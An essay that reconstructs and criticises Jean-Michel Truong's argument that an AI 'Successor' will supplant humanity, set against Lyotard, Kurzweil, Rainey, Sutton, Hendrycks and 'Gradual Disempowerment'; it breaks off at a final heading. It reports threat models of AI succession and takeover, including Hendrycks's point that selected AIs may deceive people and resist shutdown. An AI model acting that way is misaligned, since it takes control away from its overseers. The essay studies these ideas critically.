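# Jean-Michel Truong's essay "Totalement inhumaine" (2001): the argument that an artificial Successor will supplant humanity

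## The author, the essay and the ideas behind it

*Totalement inhumaine* ("Totally Inhuman") is an essay by the French novelist Jean-Michel Truong, published in 2001 by Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond, a Paris house best known for philosophy and studies of science. Truong argues that an artificial intelligence, which he calls *le Successeur* (the Successor), is taking shape in the world's computer networks and will supplant humanity. Several engineers in the United States had already predicted that machines would overtake people, and some had given dates. Truong's version is harsher than most. He expects people to behave abominably as the Successor arrives, and he looks to the machine with hope.

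### Truong and his novels

Truong was born in 1950 in the small Alsatian town of Wasselonne and studied in Strasbourg. LibraryThing's *Jean-Michel Truong*, a page that readers edit, lists two universities there, Louis Pasteur (the sciences) and Marc Bloch (the humanities), and gives his occupations as writer and lecturer. The best source for his background in AI is Hervé-Pierre Lambert's *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain* (2009), a survey of French writing about what might come after the human species. Lambert picks out five novelists, Truong, Maurice G. Dantec, Michel Houellebecq, Pierre Bordage and Serge Lehman, and writes that Truong is the only scientist among them, a specialist in artificial intelligence. He gives this one short sentence and does not say what Truong worked on, but it counts against reading the essay as a layman's fantasy about computers.

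Truong's low opinion of human conduct goes back to an earlier novel, *Reproduction interdite* (1989), in which people produce human clones in a factory in Alsace and, at the end, systematically slaughter them all. They do this without any help from a superior machine. Lambert notes that Truong draws an explicit parallel with the concentration camps.

*Le Successeur de pierre* followed ten years later. Author Wars' *Le successeur de pierre*, an entry in an online bibliography, dates the first edition to April 1999 and lists it as a 542-page book published by Denoël. According to Author Wars' *Jean-Michel Truong*, the novel won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize for science fiction and fantasy, in the category for French-language novels. Gallimard reissued it in a paperback science-fiction series in 2012. The title is a pun on *successeur de Pierre*, "successor of Peter", which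 means a pope. With a lowercase *p*, *pierre* means "stone", so the successor is made of stone or, by extension, of silicon.

Lambert treats the novel as the fictional version of the essay's prophecy. He also groups it with books by Houellebecq and Dantec in which a conquering Islam and the West are at war, as if the novelists had set out to turn Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilisations" into fiction. The novel came out two years before the essay and already had the same central figure, under the same name. A novelist can simply decide that the machine wins, but in the essay Truong was making the forecast in his own voice, so he had to add reasons to expect it.

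### What the title calls inhuman

*Inhumaine* is feminine and *Successeur* is masculine, so the title cannot be describing the Successor directly, and some feminine noun must be missing. The missing noun is probably *figure*, because a sentence on page 218, which Lambert quotes, refers to "la figure totalement inhumaine du Successeur" (the totally inhuman figure of the Successor).

The sentence comes from the end of the book, where Truong argues that just as physicists smash particles together at high energy to learn what matter is, the coming shock and the "abominations" that follow it will show what human matter is. He writes that they will also justify, by contrast, the "immense hope" that rests on the Successor. "Inhuman" can mean cruel, which fits the people in this passage, or simply "not human", which is close to praise when applied to the Successor.

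Even if people behave as badly as Truong expects, that is no evidence of how the Successor would behave. "By contrast" implies that it would behave better, but it could behave worse, or it could be the kind of thing that has no conduct to judge.

An earlier sentence, on page 51, is in some tension with the word "totally". Truong defines the Successor there as a new form of life that could take over from man "comme habitacle de la conscience", as the dwelling of consciousness. If consciousness survives the move, the Successor keeps something that many people would consider central to being human. The two sentences are compatible if "totally inhuman" describes the Successor's body, origins and loyalties but not its inner life. This is one possible reconstruction, and Truong may have meant something looser.

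Most scholars call this field "posthuman", but the word may not fit Truong's Successor. Tremblay-Cléroux and Chassay (2014), in *Les frontières de l'humain et le posthumain*, ask whether something that escapes the laws of nature can still count as *post*human, when a human being is born of a woman, lives and dies. Perhaps it would be another species altogether, as Truong's Successor is, rather than a corrected version of ours.

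### Four terms

The argument is hard to follow without four terms, two of them from biology.

A *replicator* is anything that gives rise to copies of itself with variations, so that some versions spread more than others. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the term in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A chain letter is an everyday example. If somebody adds a line threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, more recipients pass that version on, and it soon crowds out the version without the threat. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the letter itself has no intentions.

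Dawkins coined *meme* in the same book for an idea or habit that spreads from mind to mind by copying, such as clinking glasses before a drink. A meme depends on brains to replicate, as a gene depends on cells. Scholars disagree about how far the comparison holds. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy an idea the way a cell copies a gene. Instead, each person rebuilds it from hints, and if the copies are that loose, selection has much less effect.

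A system shows *emergence* when it behaves as a whole in a way that none of its parts does and nobody designed. For example, a motorway jam can drift backwards while every car in it moves forwards. Each driver brakes a little late and a little too hard, and the delay travels down the line without anyone planning it. The word "emergence" doesn't explain how such behaviour arises, so anyone who says that an intelligence will "emerge" from a network still has to explain what the parts do to produce it.

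The *substrate* of an intelligence is the physical material it runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. A recorded song also has a substrate, such as vinyl, tape or a phone's memory, and it remains the same song on each. Philosophers disagree about whether minds are like songs in this respect. Truong's word *habitacle* suggests that they are, because it implies that an intelligence occupies its substrate as a tenant occupies a home, and could move to another.

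### Thought without a body

The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard had put the substrate question to French readers in 1988, in an essay called "Can Thought Go On without a Body?". By his figure, the Sun will die in about 4.5 billion years and destroy every body on Earth. He asks whether thought, if it is a kind of software and the body its hardware, can go on running once the hardware has gone. Two speakers answer. The first, who sounds like an engineer, treats the problem as technical and thinks that physics, electronics and information science are opening a way to build objects with cognitive powers. The second doubts that thinking can be separated from the body so easily, because human thought involves suffering, desire and sexual difference, and a machine without these might process information and still not think.

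Lyotard came back to the dying Sun in "A Postmodern Fable". *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, a recent reading of both texts, follows the plot. Life resists the general slide into disorder by building more and more complex systems. Sexual reproduction develops, then societies, then language, which can refer to itself and so be used to store and criticise its own results. At the end, all research, from logic and astronautics to dietetics and sports technology, turns out to have the single purpose of remodelling or replacing the human body so that the brain can run on whatever energy the cosmos offers. Lyotard writes of a human and his or her brain, then corrects himself to "the Brain and its Human", making the human the brain's property.

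Lyotard also distinguishes two senses of "inhuman". The first is the negation of the human, which includes the separation of mind from body and the impersonal growth of technical systems. The second is something hidden inside each person that no calculation can reach, "the infinitely secret one of which the soul is hostage". Truong's Successor is inhuman in the first sense. Lyotard wants readers to stay on guard against that inhumanity, but Truong puts his hope in it. The philosopher Yuk Hui, whom the same article quotes, calls the dream of saving thought by replacing the body "an extreme humanism", because it gives up everything organic to keep the one human thing it prizes. This description fits the sentence about the dwelling of consciousness rather well, and it suggests that Truong is less of an anti-humanist than his title implies.

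Truong also differs from Lyotard in presenting the Successor as a forecast. Lyotard's fable "asks not that it be believed, only that we reflect on it".

### The forecasts of 1999

In the United States, the same question had become one of engineering and timetables. In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with image-processing programs and scaling up the result. Given how fast computers were improving, he expected robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040. He regarded such machines as humanity's children, who would inherit the future as children normally do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published the same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technical progress speeds itself up. He expected a thousand-dollar computer to match the raw processing power of a human brain by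 around 2020, and people and machines to have largely merged by the end of the century. Tremblay-Cléroux and Chassay describe Kurzweil as convinced that we will one day be able to move to another *support*, the French word for substrate.

Both men therefore offer human beings some continuity with what comes next, either as its parents or by being carried along with it. Truong offers the individual reader no such continuity, since consciousness may move to a new host without the people who now have it.

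Lambert connects the essay with this American literature through the "Singularity", the moment at which machine intelligence would outstrip the human world and succeed it. The writer Vernor Vinge launched the idea and Kurzweil took it up. Lambert calls Truong the "sombre prophet" of this moment and says that Truong's name for it is the Successor. But the definition of the Successor that Lambert then quotes describes a form of life. We can ask when a moment will come, but with a form of life we have to ask what it is made of, how it reproduces and what it needs from us.

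The comparison is also Lambert's own, and it is not evidence of borrowing. He cites Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in 2005, four years after Truong's essay. Truong could have read the two books of 1999 before he wrote the essay, but probably not in time to shape the novel that Denoël published in April of that year. Lyotard is the likelier influence because his essay was earlier and appeared in a French collection, *L'Inhumain*, but a shared adjective is weak evidence. Lyotard, Moravec and Kurzweil are best taken as parallels to Truong's thinking.

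Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, is an older parallel and a closer one to the part of Truong's thesis about networks. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the late 1940s. In Tremblay-Cléroux and Chassay's summary of its consequences, society becomes a vast computer in which people and information-processing machines both serve as relays. If people are relays, one can at least ask whether other components would do their job better.

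### French readings of the essay

Lambert's article, published in December 2009 in a journal of French studies at Kyushu University in Japan, is mainly about novelists and uses Truong's essay as an example of pessimism. Lambert writes that Truong ends with a great moment of "anti-humanist pessimism", in which the "disintegration of humanity" leads to a cosmic apocalypse.

Lambert traces this mood to three French sources: the Catholic polemic against progress in the nineteenth century, the current anxiety about national decline, and what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called aesthetic repugnance raised to a moral level, which Geertz found in Flaubert and Lévi-Strauss, among others. Lambert illustrates these mainly from Dantec and Houellebecq, so it is less certain how well they fit Truong. The closing sentence about "immense hope" fits them poorly, because a writer in the tradition of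 the curse has no use for a successor to believe in.

Truong fits just as awkwardly into the scheme of the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, which Lambert reports. In *Humain, post-humain* (2003), Lecourt divided the debate between prophets of technology, whom Lambert locates mostly in America, and prophets of catastrophe, mostly European. Truong expects the same future as the prophets of technology but describes it in the language of the prophets of catastrophe. Reading the essay as the product of a national bad mood can explain its tone, but it doesn't show whether its premises are true or its argument is sound.

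The French setting helps explain why it was literary scholars who took up Truong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on such questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but France, Lambert observes, had no academic opening of that kind, and the posthuman appeared there mainly in novels and the visual arts. When Tremblay-Cléroux and Chassay sketched the range of opinion in 2014, they included Francis Fukuyama, Donna Haraway, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Leon Kass, but not Truong.

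In 2017 Tony Thorström of Uppsala University published a close reading of Truong's novel *Le Successeur de pierre*, in an article whose title, as UGA Éditions lists it, begins "Vers une ontologie de l'émergence". Thorström argues that Truong invites readers to give up a view of identity that centres on the human being and divides mind from body, and to think of mind and body as emerging together with the technologies around them. If that is right, the novel differs from the essay on this point, because the essay's consciousness can leave one dwelling for another and so must be separate from what houses it.

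## What the Successor is and how it would use human beings

In a passage Lambert quotes from page 51, Truong defines the Successor as a new form of life "susceptible" of following man as the dwelling of consciousness. The French *susceptible de* means "capable of" or "liable to", so Truong defines the Successor by what it could do and still has to argue that it will.

The Successor consists of the world's computers, the programs that run on them, the connections between them and, at least at first, the human activity that feeds them. Nobody designs the whole, so any intelligence it has is emergent. Unlike a robot, it isn't confined to one body in one place, and it could lose a thousand machines much as a person loses skin cells. It also has no authors and no single task, unlike Deep Blue, the most famous AI of the years before the essay. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion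 Garry Kasparov in May 1997, did no learning and relied on what chess experts had coded into it, as Leroux and Larivée (2025) point out in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*.

The Successor descends only from things that humans make and do, and is not an improved human being. Other novelists in Lambert's survey imagine biologically altered descendants of humans. In Maurice G. Dantec's *Babylon Babies*, a surrogate mother gives birth to mutant twins who are supposed to found a new human line. The clones in Michel Houellebecq's *La possibilité d'une île* live longer because a genetic change has removed nearly all their need to eat or reproduce.

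The definition includes no aims, and the argument doesn't require them, since a cold virus spreads without any. The definition does allow that the Successor could come to house consciousness, but leaves open whether it would then be one mind or millions.

Truong's argument works only if human activity is like food for the Successor, which might then replace it with something else. If human activity is instead part of the Successor, as residents' comings and goings are part of a city, the Successor cannot get rid of people without losing part of itself. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Leroux and Larivée recall, used human activity as food. It built its model from Twitter posts and was producing racist remarks within 24 hours. Twitter's users supplied the material, and the program then made its own sentences out of it.

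His thesis is that the Successor uses human beings as hosts, as a virus uses a cell, and drops them when it can live without them. One can reconstruct the argument in four premises:

1. Human beings are neither the only possible bearers of intelligence nor the last.
2. The network evolves, because its contents get copied, the copies vary, and some versions spread more than others.
3. People maintain and extend the network for motives of their own, and so act as its hosts.
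4. Once the network can sustain itself, it has no use for them.

The wording and numbering are not Truong's. The reasons below are the ones that seem to support each premise best, and they may differ from his.

### Intelligence without human beings

Intelligence did not start with humans. Crows make tools and octopuses solve puzzles with brains very unlike ours, and there is no known reason for evolution to stop at present-day *Homo sapiens*. But crows and octopuses are also made of cells, so to extend the argument to a network of computers, Truong needs the further claim that intelligence can change its substrate.

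Leroux and Larivée dispute this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Mandarin sits in a room with boxes of Mandarin symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the book and passes out symbols that are correct answers. The room seems to understand Mandarin, but the man understands none of it. Leroux and Larivée think that language models have likewise learned to respond without grasping what the sentences mean.

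The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the question is whether the whole system of man, book and boxes understands Mandarin. No single neuron understands it either. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and did everything in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers have never settled the dispute.

For most of Truong's purposes, machines don't have to understand what they are doing. If the answers from Searle's Chinese room are good enough, the room can take over the work of anyone who answers letters in Mandarin, whether or not it understands the letters. The thought experiment doesn't establish any limit on what machines can do, so it gives no reason to think they can't supplant humanity.

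Searle's argument does threaten the definition, though. Truong's Successor is supposed to be a dwelling for consciousness, and if Searle is right and his point also applies to consciousness, the machines might not be conscious. They could then take over everything without being a Successor by Truong's own definition, and the "immense hope" of his last page would have no basis. So the premise is fairly strong if "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems, but much weaker if it includes having an inner life, which is what Truong seems to care about.

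Leroux and Larivée also object that present AI cannot generalise outside its own field, citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's remark that a two-year-old easily outdoes neural networks. That was a fair description of Deep Blue, but it is now out of date, since a single language model can write software, translate a letter and work through a mathematical proof.

### Does the network evolve?

In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU arrived in millions of inboxes as an attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened it on a vulnerable computer, it mailed itself to everyone in their address book. Its code was easy to read and edit, and within days other people had released altered versions, including one disguised as a receipt for a Mother's Day order. Because it spread by copying and its copies varied, the worm was a replicator in the full sense. Truong's essay came out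 the following year, when few readers would have needed persuading that programs could multiply on the internet.

Saying that the network itself evolves is a bigger step. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey sets out what that would require in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (*Comptes Rendus Biologies*, 2026). Biologists already have a theory of how separate lineages combine into a new individual, as when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell. Rainey asks about a less familiar case, in which a lineage produces something from within itself that later becomes a new evolutionary individual, or part of one.

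Truong's conditions are the ordinary ones for natural selection, applied at the right level. The candidate must vary and reproduce, and its offspring must resemble it closely enough for differences in success to be inherited. A duplicated gene can change the evolution of a cell, but it remains a component of that cell. Language has transformed human life and passes from one generation to the next, but it depends on the populations that speak it.

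A cancer that dogs pass to one another began as the cells of a single dog, escaped the controls of that dog's body, and has continued as a separate lineage ever since, accumulating mutations under natural selection. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish also have transmissible cancers. So a lineage can produce a new evolving population out of its own tissue, which is roughly what Truong expects humanity to do with its machines.

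The ILOVEYOU worm met these conditions, at least for a few weeks, with people supplying most of the variation. The internet of 2001 was growing very fast, but it did not meet them, because natural selection needs a population and there was only one internet, which had no offspring.

Rainey puts large language models among systems that persist without descent. They don't reproduce, but developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps what the last one gained. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Such systems can still change the conditions under which people live and evolve.

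That seems right for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. It fits less well when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download. People copy these models, train the copies further and release the results. Popular models end up with many descendants, while others have none. People choose most of the changes on purpose, so the process is closer to pigeon breeding than to evolution in the wild, but Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon breeding because he thought the two processes had a lot in common. Open models therefore come nearer to Rainey's second possible route, replicating AI lineages, than his general description of language models suggests. Still, it is the family of models that evolves, rather than the network that hosts them.

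Truong could answer that the Successor is more like an ecosystem. A forest has no offspring, yet it changes as the species in it evolve. But the inhabitants of a forest mostly compete with or eat one another, and nobody expects a forest to act as a single party and take over from anything.

A better answer is to give up the Darwinian claim and keep the forecast. A system that persists and carries its improvements forward can become very capable without reproducing, and probably faster than it would through natural selection. But Truong could then call the Successor a "form of life" only as a metaphor, and could no longer cite a general law of biology to support the forecast that it will grow. Its growth would depend on engineers continuing to improve it.

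### Hosts and users

In Truong's picture, people can help the Successor without intending to. They pay for their connections, write programs, post photographs and replace broken disks for money, company or amusement, and hardly anyone does it for the sake of a future machine intelligence. In the same way, a person with a cold who goes to work to earn a living spreads the virus as effectively as someone who set out to spread it.

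The obvious objection is that this describes every tool. People make many hammers for their own reasons, but that doesn't make carpenters the hammers' hosts. If "host" means only "someone who keeps a thing going because it is useful", the premise is true but no cause for alarm.

Two comparisons help show what "host" should mean beyond depending on something for survival. Modern societies depend on electricity grids so completely that a long failure would kill many people. People also maintain grids and extend them into new territory. Yet it would be odd to call them the grid's hosts. Engineers run a line up a valley because someone there wants power, and they replace equipment that serves its users badly.

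Gut bacteria, by contrast, live and multiply inside us. Their strains vary, and those that are good at staying in a gut and spreading to others become common. Many also help us by breaking down fibre that our own enzymes can't. We are their hosts, yet both sides benefit. So being a host need not involve harm, and it doesn't imply that the guest will eventually displace the host.

A type of transformer spreads because people judge that it serves them, whereas a strain of gut bacteria spreads because of whatever gets it into more guts, whether or not it benefits the host. Evidence for Truong's premise would therefore come from things on the network that spread even when they are no use to the people who spread them.

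The ILOVEYOU worm spread because people were curious enough to open it, though it was useless to them. A false rumour can spread in a similar way by making people angry. A spreadsheet program, like an electrical transformer, spreads because people find it useful. The internet contains both kinds of thing, so people are hosts to some of its contents and simply users of the rest. Its cables and data centres look much more like the electrical grid.

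Rainey describes a possible future in which the host relation would go much further. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions were all encoded in an AI system, that system could be copied to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour the firms that produced the most such descendants. Rainey thinks these firms would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the system's routines. The staff would still come to work for their own reasons, mainly their wages, but they would be hosts to the system in the same sense that people are hosts to their gut microbes.

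Rainey offers this as a possibility and doesn't report any firm that works this way. It is still the best support for Truong's premise, because it shows how ordinary self-interest could sustain a system that selects people to keep itself going. Dantec, according to Lambert, similarly feared a new "voluntary servitude", in which people chain themselves to a tyranny of their own making. He wanted to organise resistance to it.

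### Doing without people

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, power stations that burn coal or gas would run out of fuel, and nuclear reactors would shut down as the grid became unstable. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels would last longer, but the lines that carry their power need constant maintenance. In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because power lines in Ohio had sagged into untrimmed trees. To keep its electricity, a network would need a way to get trees trimmed and much other work done.

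The Successor would also need its hardware repaired. Servers wear out within years, and the undersea cables between continents break many times a year. Each time, a ship has to go out, lift the ends and splice them. Programs can already write and fix other programs, but they can't do much to fix a broken cable.

Chip making is probably the hardest part for a network on its own. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers, which depend in turn on mines, glassworks and chemical plants. The network could fall back on older, simpler chips that are easier to make, but even those need very pure materials, dust-free rooms and a way to replace equipment that fails.

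All this physical work would need robots or other machines. Industrial robots have welded and painted car bodies for decades, but they mostly repeat set movements in buildings that people design, supply and maintain, and people repair them when they break down. Trimming a tree beside a power line or splicing a cable on a rolling ship is much harder to automate, because the job is different every time. To replace one of ASML's machines, the network would need robots at every stage of the supply chain, from the mine onwards.

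Truong can reply that his argument only requires the network to become self-sufficient eventually. Each of these jobs is a physical process that human bodies already perform, and firms have strong motives to automate it. This is a good reply, because the limits of today's robots affect how soon the network could do without people but don't show that it never could.

The dog tumour raises a different doubt. It broke away from the animal that produced it and has evolved on its own for thousands of years, but it still can't live without dogs. AI lineages that replicated and evolved by themselves could likewise depend on human hosts for a very long time, and a version that destroyed those hosts too early would perish with them.

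Rainey's own warning is also milder than Truong's. When the complex cell formed, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the information and control, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that humans could end up as the mitochondria of a human–AI individual, and that having created the AI would not protect them. But he describes the role as "essential but subordinate", and nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria, or some remnant of them, for well over a billion years. At least one exception is closer to Truong's view. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe found in the gut of a chinchilla, has lost its mitochondria altogether, apparently after it acquired bacterial genes that did the one job for which it still needed mitochondria. So a partner can disappear once something else does its work, although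 this is very rare among complex cells.

A Successor that had no use for people would have reason to get rid of them only if keeping them took resources or they obstructed one of its aims. The decline of working horses is an example of the first case. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them and owners would not keep paying for their feed. But farm horses depended on their owners for food, whereas people fed themselves before there was a network, and an indifferent Successor might leave them to do so again.

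The Successor might also compete with people for land, water and electricity. People have driven many species to extinction by ploughing up their habitats, without having any use for them or hostility towards them. Of the possible additions to Truong's argument, this would help most, because the Successor would need no malice and hardly any aim. But it would have to keep growing until little was left over, and a network that only maintains itself need not do that.

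Delfour (2016) opens *Humiliation prométhéenne* with a passage published in 1964 by the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who wrote that there is little reason to fear that machines with brains will supplant man on earth, and that the risks lie within the human species. Robots will hunt people through a forest of pipes, he wrote, only if another man has set them to do it. Leroi-Gourhan was thinking of machines whose behaviour somebody had fixed in advance. A system that learns can do things nobody set it to do, so the "only" is too strong now. But a network that still needed some people could do great harm to others on those people's behalf, long before it could make its own chips.

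## Why Truong thinks it cannot be stopped, and why AI safety researchers disagree

The four premises leave open whether people could see the Successor coming and decide to stop it. The forecast that the Successor will come is separate from the fatalist claim that no human choice can prevent it, and from the verdict that people should accept it or even welcome it. Someone can hold any one of these views without holding the others. A doctor who expects a patient to die may still think an operation would save him if he agreed to it, and a doctor who thinks no operation could help need not welcome the death.

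### What Truong claims

Truong certainly forecasts the Successor's coming, and his "immense hope" suggests that he welcomes it.

Truong's reasons for thinking that nobody can prevent the Successor from supplanting humanity are harder to establish. The best clue is that the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023), in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, calls the essay's title "Teilhardian". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was moving towards greater complexity and consciousness, and would finally converge on what he called the Omega Point. In Besnier's summary, Truong argues that human evolution gradually sheds the weight of the body, perhaps until a Last Judgement at which consciousness will have left "cet encombrant esquif" (that cumbersome little boat).

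If Besnier is right, the belief that evolution moves towards consciousness could support all of Truong's claims. On this view, the Successor will come, people can delay it but not stop it, and its arrival is good. This is a reconstruction from a single sentence of summary, but it would explain how a book so grim about people can end in hope.

But most biologists don't think evolution has a direction. Tapeworms have lost their guts and cave fish their eyes, because simpler bodies did better where they lived. Even a real trend towards complexity would not guarantee any particular next step. Besnier is also cautious in his wording, using *éventuellement*, which means "perhaps" but which English readers easily mistake for "eventually". Neither he nor Lambert reports a date from Truong, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates that anyone can check.

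Truong can also argue for fatalism from the host thesis, without relying on Teilhard. If people extend the network for countless private reasons, nobody is in a position to decide against it. But this doesn't show that the Successor will come whatever people do. The idle argument, an ancient puzzle, says that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that calling the doctor may be part of how you recover. The Successor likewise depends on what its hosts do, and it would not arrive if they all stopped. Truong can claim at most that people could stop but won't, which is a prediction about human behaviour that evidence can count against.

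The eradication of smallpox is some evidence against Truong's argument. The virus was a replicator whose only hosts were humans, who spread it through everyday contact. Yet the World Health Organization led a vaccination campaign that ended natural transmission in 1977, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Hosts can therefore act together against a replicator that depends on them. The comparison is limited, though, because many people make money from computers and hardly anyone had a reason to keep smallpox.

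The verdict needs its own argument, because something can be both unavoidable and bad. Besnier compares those who long for the end of the human with the Gnostics, sects of the first Christian centuries who believed that a clumsy or malevolent maker had botched the Creation. The comparison suits Truong quite well, since he too thinks poorly of humanity as it is and looks forward to its replacement. Besnier would rather people accepted being vulnerable and finite. He fears that posthumanism has a future, at least as a guiding idea for new technology, but he sees nothing desirable in it.

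The verdict can also affect whether the forecast comes true. If people do have a choice, those who welcome the Successor, or merely believe that opposing it is useless, will be less inclined to oppose it.

### A race between two players

Truong has a better argument from profit and rivalry than from evolution. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. Two players, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to stop or continue building ever more powerful AI. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second, and higher is better.

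| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to stop, A gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by continuing. If A expects B to continue, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case, and the same holds for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player has to be stupid or wicked, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave it worse off.

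Suppose someone fines each player 2 for continuing. Continuing alone then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from stopping. Continuing alongside the other player yields −1, which is less than the 0 from stopping, so stopping is now the best choice whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 is enough, because a player never gains more than 1 by continuing. If the enforcer catches offenders only some of the time, a fine of 2 works if the chance of being caught is above one half, and a fine of 10 works if it is above one in ten.

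The fatalist will reply that no one can impose such a fine on the whole world. One country can punish its own companies, but a rival abroad will go on, and the first country will then regret its restraint. Besnier reports a similar view from the French surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, who thinks people must board the AI train or stay on the platform as "chimpanzees of the future". Besnier takes this to mean that no choice is left, but Alexandre is describing a choice in which one option is terrible, and that could change if everyone else agreed to stay behind as well.

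The strength of the fatalist's reply depends on how hard it is to detect cheating. A government can hide a few programmers fairly easily, but a data centre that draws as much power as a city is much harder to conceal. The most advanced chips also all depend on ASML's machines. So a ban on the largest projects looks enforceable in principle, at least while they need that much hardware. If better methods let small groups do the same work on ordinary computers, the fatalist's case becomes much stronger.

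The 4 in the table is also open to question, because it assumes that a player who continues alone wins something. If Truong is right, the Successor discards its hosts, including whoever finished first. Suppose, then, that both players get 0 as soon as either of them continues. A player now gets 3 if both stop and 0 otherwise, so neither gains by continuing, even without a fine. Players who fully believed Truong's forecast would have no reason to race. His fatalism therefore depends on players who don't believe him, or who expect many profitable years before the Successor can do without them. There are plenty of both, but they can change their minds about the danger, which would change the game.

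### Sutton, Hendrycks and "Gradual Disempowerment"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), comes closest to holding all of Truong's views. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023 and restated his case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and that there is no consensus on how to run the world. He argued that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AIs or AI-augmented people is inevitable.

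Only Sutton's point about government concerns what people can choose, and it repeats the fatalist's reply. It does not establish his conclusion, because countries can cooperate without a world government. In 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, though, and it is unclear what the substitute for a superhuman AI would be. Sutton's point about power describes a tendency with many exceptions, because the cleverest people often work for someone else. The gap in intelligence is wider between species, and the record there supports Sutton. Humans have power over chimpanzees, for example.

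Sutton is cheerful about succession. Like Moravec, he thinks people could regard the machines as their offspring, and he expects nothing like Truong's abominations. He agreed with Patel that people should try to make the change voluntary instead of having it imposed on them. In his view, then, people can influence how succession happens but can't prevent it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the Darwinian case in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), written in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI agents were still mostly an idea. He argued that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever AIs serve them best in competition. These AIs may well deceive people, gather influence and be difficult to switch off, even if nobody wanted those traits. This resembles Truong's evolving network, but Hendrycks applies selection to a population of AIs, where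 it can work.

Hendrycks meant the paper as a warning. He proposed designing the motives of AIs with care, restricting what they may do and building institutions that reward cooperation. These measures could work because selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people set much of the environment. Dogs, for example, become gentler when breeders stop rewarding aggression. In 2025 Hendrycks wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argued that rival states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one of them control over the rest, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter such projects. States could then penalise these projects without a world government. This also sounds dangerous, because a state might misjudge what its rival was building, or answer sabotage with war.

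"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, does the most to repair Truong's argument. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve human beings as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But these institutions have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does more and more of this work, the need disappears. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly depend on taxing them.

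The trends could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that raises its revenue from those companies would have little reason to refuse. People could lose power gradually, without any AI plotting against them.

This resolves a difficulty with Truong's fourth premise. His Successor seemed to need robots that could splice cables and build chip factories before it could do without its hosts. On Kulveit's account, most people could lose their bargaining power, and with it their influence, long before then, even while some of them were still repairing the cables. A few essential workers cannot bargain for everyone else, especially if they are easy to replace.

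Kulveit and his co-authors don't call the outcome inevitable. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how far AI may take over decisions in government and the economy, and strengthening democratic institutions. But of the safety arguments discussed here, theirs is probably the easiest for a fatalist to accept, because they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process and that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough.

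### The danger as a conditional

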